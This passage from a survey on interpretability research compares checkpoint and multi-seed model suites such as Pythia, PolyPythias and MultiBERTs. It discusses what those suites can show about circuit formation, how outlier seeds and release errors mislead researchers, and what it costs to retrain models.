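Intermediate checkpoints can show only that a circuit formed between one saved copy of a model and the next. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved their models at the start of training, at ten steps from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens). *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled checkpoints of larger models, including OLMo-2, at intervals of 20 billion tokens or more. Name movers appeared in Pythia between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, so samples 20 billion tokens apart could miss their formation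 entirely.

The checkpoint from step 0 contains the random starting weights, so anyone can measure the initialization scale even if the paper doesn't report it.

Checkpoints also let researchers change something and rerun only the end of training. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some runs on text in which most pronouns were feminine, and this reduced the models' measured gender bias. The same approach could test a late change in weight decay, but not the number of heads or the position encoding, which designers must choose before training starts.

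### Suites with several seeds

In 2021, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google released 25 copies of BERT-Base with their paper *The MultiBERTs*. BERT-Base is a 12-layer transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Five of the copies come with 28 intermediate checkpoints each. Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact (one set of weights) from the procedure that produced it, and argue that studying a single artifact reveals little about the procedure.

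Stanford's Mistral project, unrelated to the French company, released ten GPT-2 runs in the same year, five the size of GPT-2 small and five the size of GPT-2 medium, with about 600 checkpoints per run. The small models closely resemble the one in which Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit, although Stanford trained them on an open imitation of OpenAI's data. Researchers could therefore look for the whole circuit in five retrained copies without training any models themselves.

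Pythia has 16 models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on the Pile and the other on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added training runs with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Including the five existing runs, there are now 50 at these sizes, each with 154 checkpoints.

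A new seed in PolyPythias changes both the starting weights and the data. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so models with different seeds don't train on exactly the same sequences. If their circuits differ, comparing them can't show which change was responsible. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes a better design for separating the two effects, with ten one-billion-parameter models that differ only in their starting weights and ten that differ only in data order.

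The largest models trained with several seeds are in the Delphi suite. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses three seeds at each size, up to 9.7 billion parameters.

### Suites that vary the architecture

The Pythia models differ in more than size. The 410M model has 24 layers, each with 16 heads of size 64, while the 1B model has 16 layers, each with 8 heads of size 256. The learning rate also falls as the models get larger. If a circuit appears in one size and not another, any of these differences could explain it.

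Another suite, *DataDecide* (2025), covers 14 sizes and 25 sets of training data, with three seeds, but it was designed to compare training data. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained the Parc models to compare architectures. These include transformers of the Pythia design and two recurrent alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. Models with the same seed were trained on the same text at the same steps, so the comparison is well controlled. But Mamba and RWKV lack a transformer's attention heads, so the suite can't show the effect of changing the number of heads. Training also stopped after about 2.1 billion tokens, around the point where previous-token heads appear in Pythia.

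Bali and colleagues published the weights of all 1,210 models in their study of attention heads, and these models are the closest thing to a suite for testing architecture choices.

| Suite | Models | Seeds | Checkpoints per run | What varies besides the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base | 25 | 28 extra for five runs | Nothing |
| Mistral GPT-2 | GPT-2 small and medium | 5 per size | About 600 | Size |
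| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 1 | 154 | Size, duplicates in the data |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 10 per size | 154 | Size |
| DataDecide | 4M to 1B | 3 | Over 30,000 in total | Size, training data |
| Parc | 130M to 169M | 6 per architecture | 73 | Transformer, Mamba or RWKV |
| Bali and colleagues | 2 to 12 layers | 50, or 5 for GPT-2 small | None described | Heads, layers, MLPs, optimizer |

None of these suites includes models that differ only in position encoding, normalization placement, initialization scale or number of key-value heads. A matched release would help most for these settings.

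### Releases made for interpretability

Some groups also publish their analysis tools. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the unembedding matrix develops, comes with trained feature dictionaries for three Pythia models and OLMo-2 7B, based on 32 checkpoints of each. It also includes checkpoints from controlled 31-million-parameter runs. *LensLapse* (2026) is a web page that applies the logit lens to Pythia's training history. It can run 20 checkpoints each of the 14M and 70M models in a browser, so students without a GPU can use it.

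Publishing a sparse autoencoder or transcoder removes one source of disagreement, because everyone can examine the same features. But training with another seed would give a partly different dictionary, so ten papers that use the same published autoencoder could all describe a feature that a second autoencoder would lack. Training and publishing three or four autoencoders with different seeds would take little compute compared with training another language model.

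### The case for publishing training histories

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for studying how models develop. They compare AI developers who patch unwanted behaviour after training, without asking why it arose, to film crews who leave problems for the editors. They argue that interpretability has a similar weakness, because most circuit studies describe one finished model and can't explain why training produced the circuit.

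One of their examples is neurons in image models that respond to a single class of object. These neurons seemed promising for explaining how the models work until researchers found that they harmed performance. A later study of training explained them as left over from its early stages, an origin nobody could have identified from the final weights.

One proposal is to measure progress by what researchers can do with a theory of training. The first step is to predict a model's properties before training ends, the second to correct a run that is going wrong, and the third to design a procedure that reliably produces the desired properties. Scaling laws already predict a model's loss fairly well, but no comparable theory predicts its circuits.

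The best evidence for releasing training histories is a correction to Pythia's own results. Biderman and colleagues expected their models to memorize text from late in training more often than earlier text, but in 2023 they found no effect of order. Later researchers, some using the same models, applied better methods and found the effect. They could do this because the release included the data order and the intermediate checkpoints.

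*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* does not set out a release policy, and two of its six authors work at EleutherAI, the organization behind Pythia. A training history is also limited evidence about causes. If a circuit and an ability appear at the same step, one may have produced the other, or both may depend on something else. The paper's example of a convincing test involved changing when a model developed its internal representation of syntax, to see whether its grammar changed too. Saved checkpoints aren't enough for that test because it requires new training runs.

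### When the shared model is unusual

When many researchers study the same checkpoint, they can mistake an unusual model for a typical one. Two of the ten 410M models in PolyPythias had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. If EleutherAI had released only one of the ten, chosen at random, there would have been a one in five chance that it was one of these outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues found no such outliers at the four smaller sizes.

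In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of the eight seeds trained with an ordinary recipe failed to converge. Their perplexities were 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the rest. A perplexity of 39.5 is clearly abnormal, but 21.6 might pass as normal if there were no other seeds to compare it with. The paper also warns that broken models can be "deceptively legible", so an interpretability researcher might prefer one to a model that converged.

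The original BERT was slightly unusual too. It beat all 25 MultiBERTs at recognizing duplicate questions but did worse than them at answering questions about a passage. Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce it exactly and had to use a newer version of the training data because the original data was unavailable. They think chance and differences in the setup may both have contributed to the unusual results.

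Releases can also contain mistakes. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined 40 checkpoints of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, and found that ten were byte-identical duplicates. The researchers discarded both members of each pair because they couldn't tell which had the right label. Michaelov and colleagues found one checkpoint in a Mistral GPT-2 run that behaved unlike its neighbours.

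Even the name of a model can be ambiguous. EleutherAI retrained the Pythia suite and replaced the first version in March 2023, partly because it had trained three sizes with twice the batch size of the others. It had also renamed the models that January, so the former 1.3B is now the 1.4B. A paper from that period needs to specify the version, and readers can still get the old weights to check the paper.

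### Closed models

No public suite of checkpoints can confirm a finding about a model whose weights are secret. Outsiders can test whether the method works on an open model, as Goodfire did when it applied Anthropic's circuit tracing to GPT-2, but such a test can't show whether a particular feature exists in Claude. If the open model gives a different result, the company can reasonably reply that the difference comes from the models.

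A company could let outside researchers run ablations on the closed model without giving them the weights. The researchers could then reproduce a finding, provided they could choose their own prompts and controls. Replicating it would still require a second training run, which only the company could do.

### What releases and retraining cost

Publishing a small model costs almost nothing. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues has roughly 226,000 weights, which fit in less than a megabyte. The 165 MultiBERTs checkpoints take up about 68 gigabytes. The full set of Pythia 12B checkpoints takes up about 3.7 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing that much data is inconvenient but still much cheaper than training the model again.

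| Model | Computing time for one copy | For ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 575-lab's larger modular-addition network | 21 minutes on one GPU | 3.5 hours |
| BERT-Base, MultiBERTs | 1,728 TPU-hours | 17,280 |
| Pythia 70M | 510 A100-hours | 5,100 |
| Pythia 410M | 2,540 A100-hours | 25,400 |
| 1B model, *Signal and Noise* | About 1,150 H100-hours | 11,500 |
| Pythia 12B | 72,300 A100-hours | 723,000 |

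The rows are based on different chips, so the comparison is only rough. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million and decided to train one copy of each model instead. That justification doesn't apply to toy models, since training ten copies takes an afternoon.

Sometimes models retrained from different seeds exist, but outside researchers can't use them. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a group that trained ten such Llama-2-7B models and analysed 21 checkpoints, none of them public. At Pythia 6.9B's training speed, repeating that work would take about 235,000 A100-hours.

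A matched suite would be feasible at a smaller scale. Training models the size of Pythia-160M with four different key-value head counts and five seeds each would take about 20,600 A100-hours, less than a third of the A100-hours needed to train one Pythia 12B. Stopping after 20 billion tokens would reduce that to about 1,400 hours and still cover the period when many known circuits form. It would miss later changes, such as when a head in Pythia-160M stopped moving names at about 30 billion tokens.

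### When a release can replace a description

A release can replace a written account of the architecture if it includes a configuration file, but the weights alone may not be enough. A 512-by-512 query matrix could belong to eight heads of size 64 or sixteen of size 32, and it would be stored the same way in both cases. Pythia's main text says only that the models use rotary embeddings, while the configuration table in its appendix shows that they apply to just a quarter of each head's dimensions.

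Reproducing a finding requires the prompts and analysis code as well as the released checkpoint, because the weights don't record the type of ablation or the threshold for including a component. Replicating it also requires the training code and data, preferably with the data order and the step-0 checkpoint.

The paper itself still has to state which models its claim covers, how many copies the researchers trained and how they chose the one they released. If *Through the Looking Glass* had published only its best seed, even with perfect code and a complete configuration, the files would not have shown that three of the eight seeds had failed.
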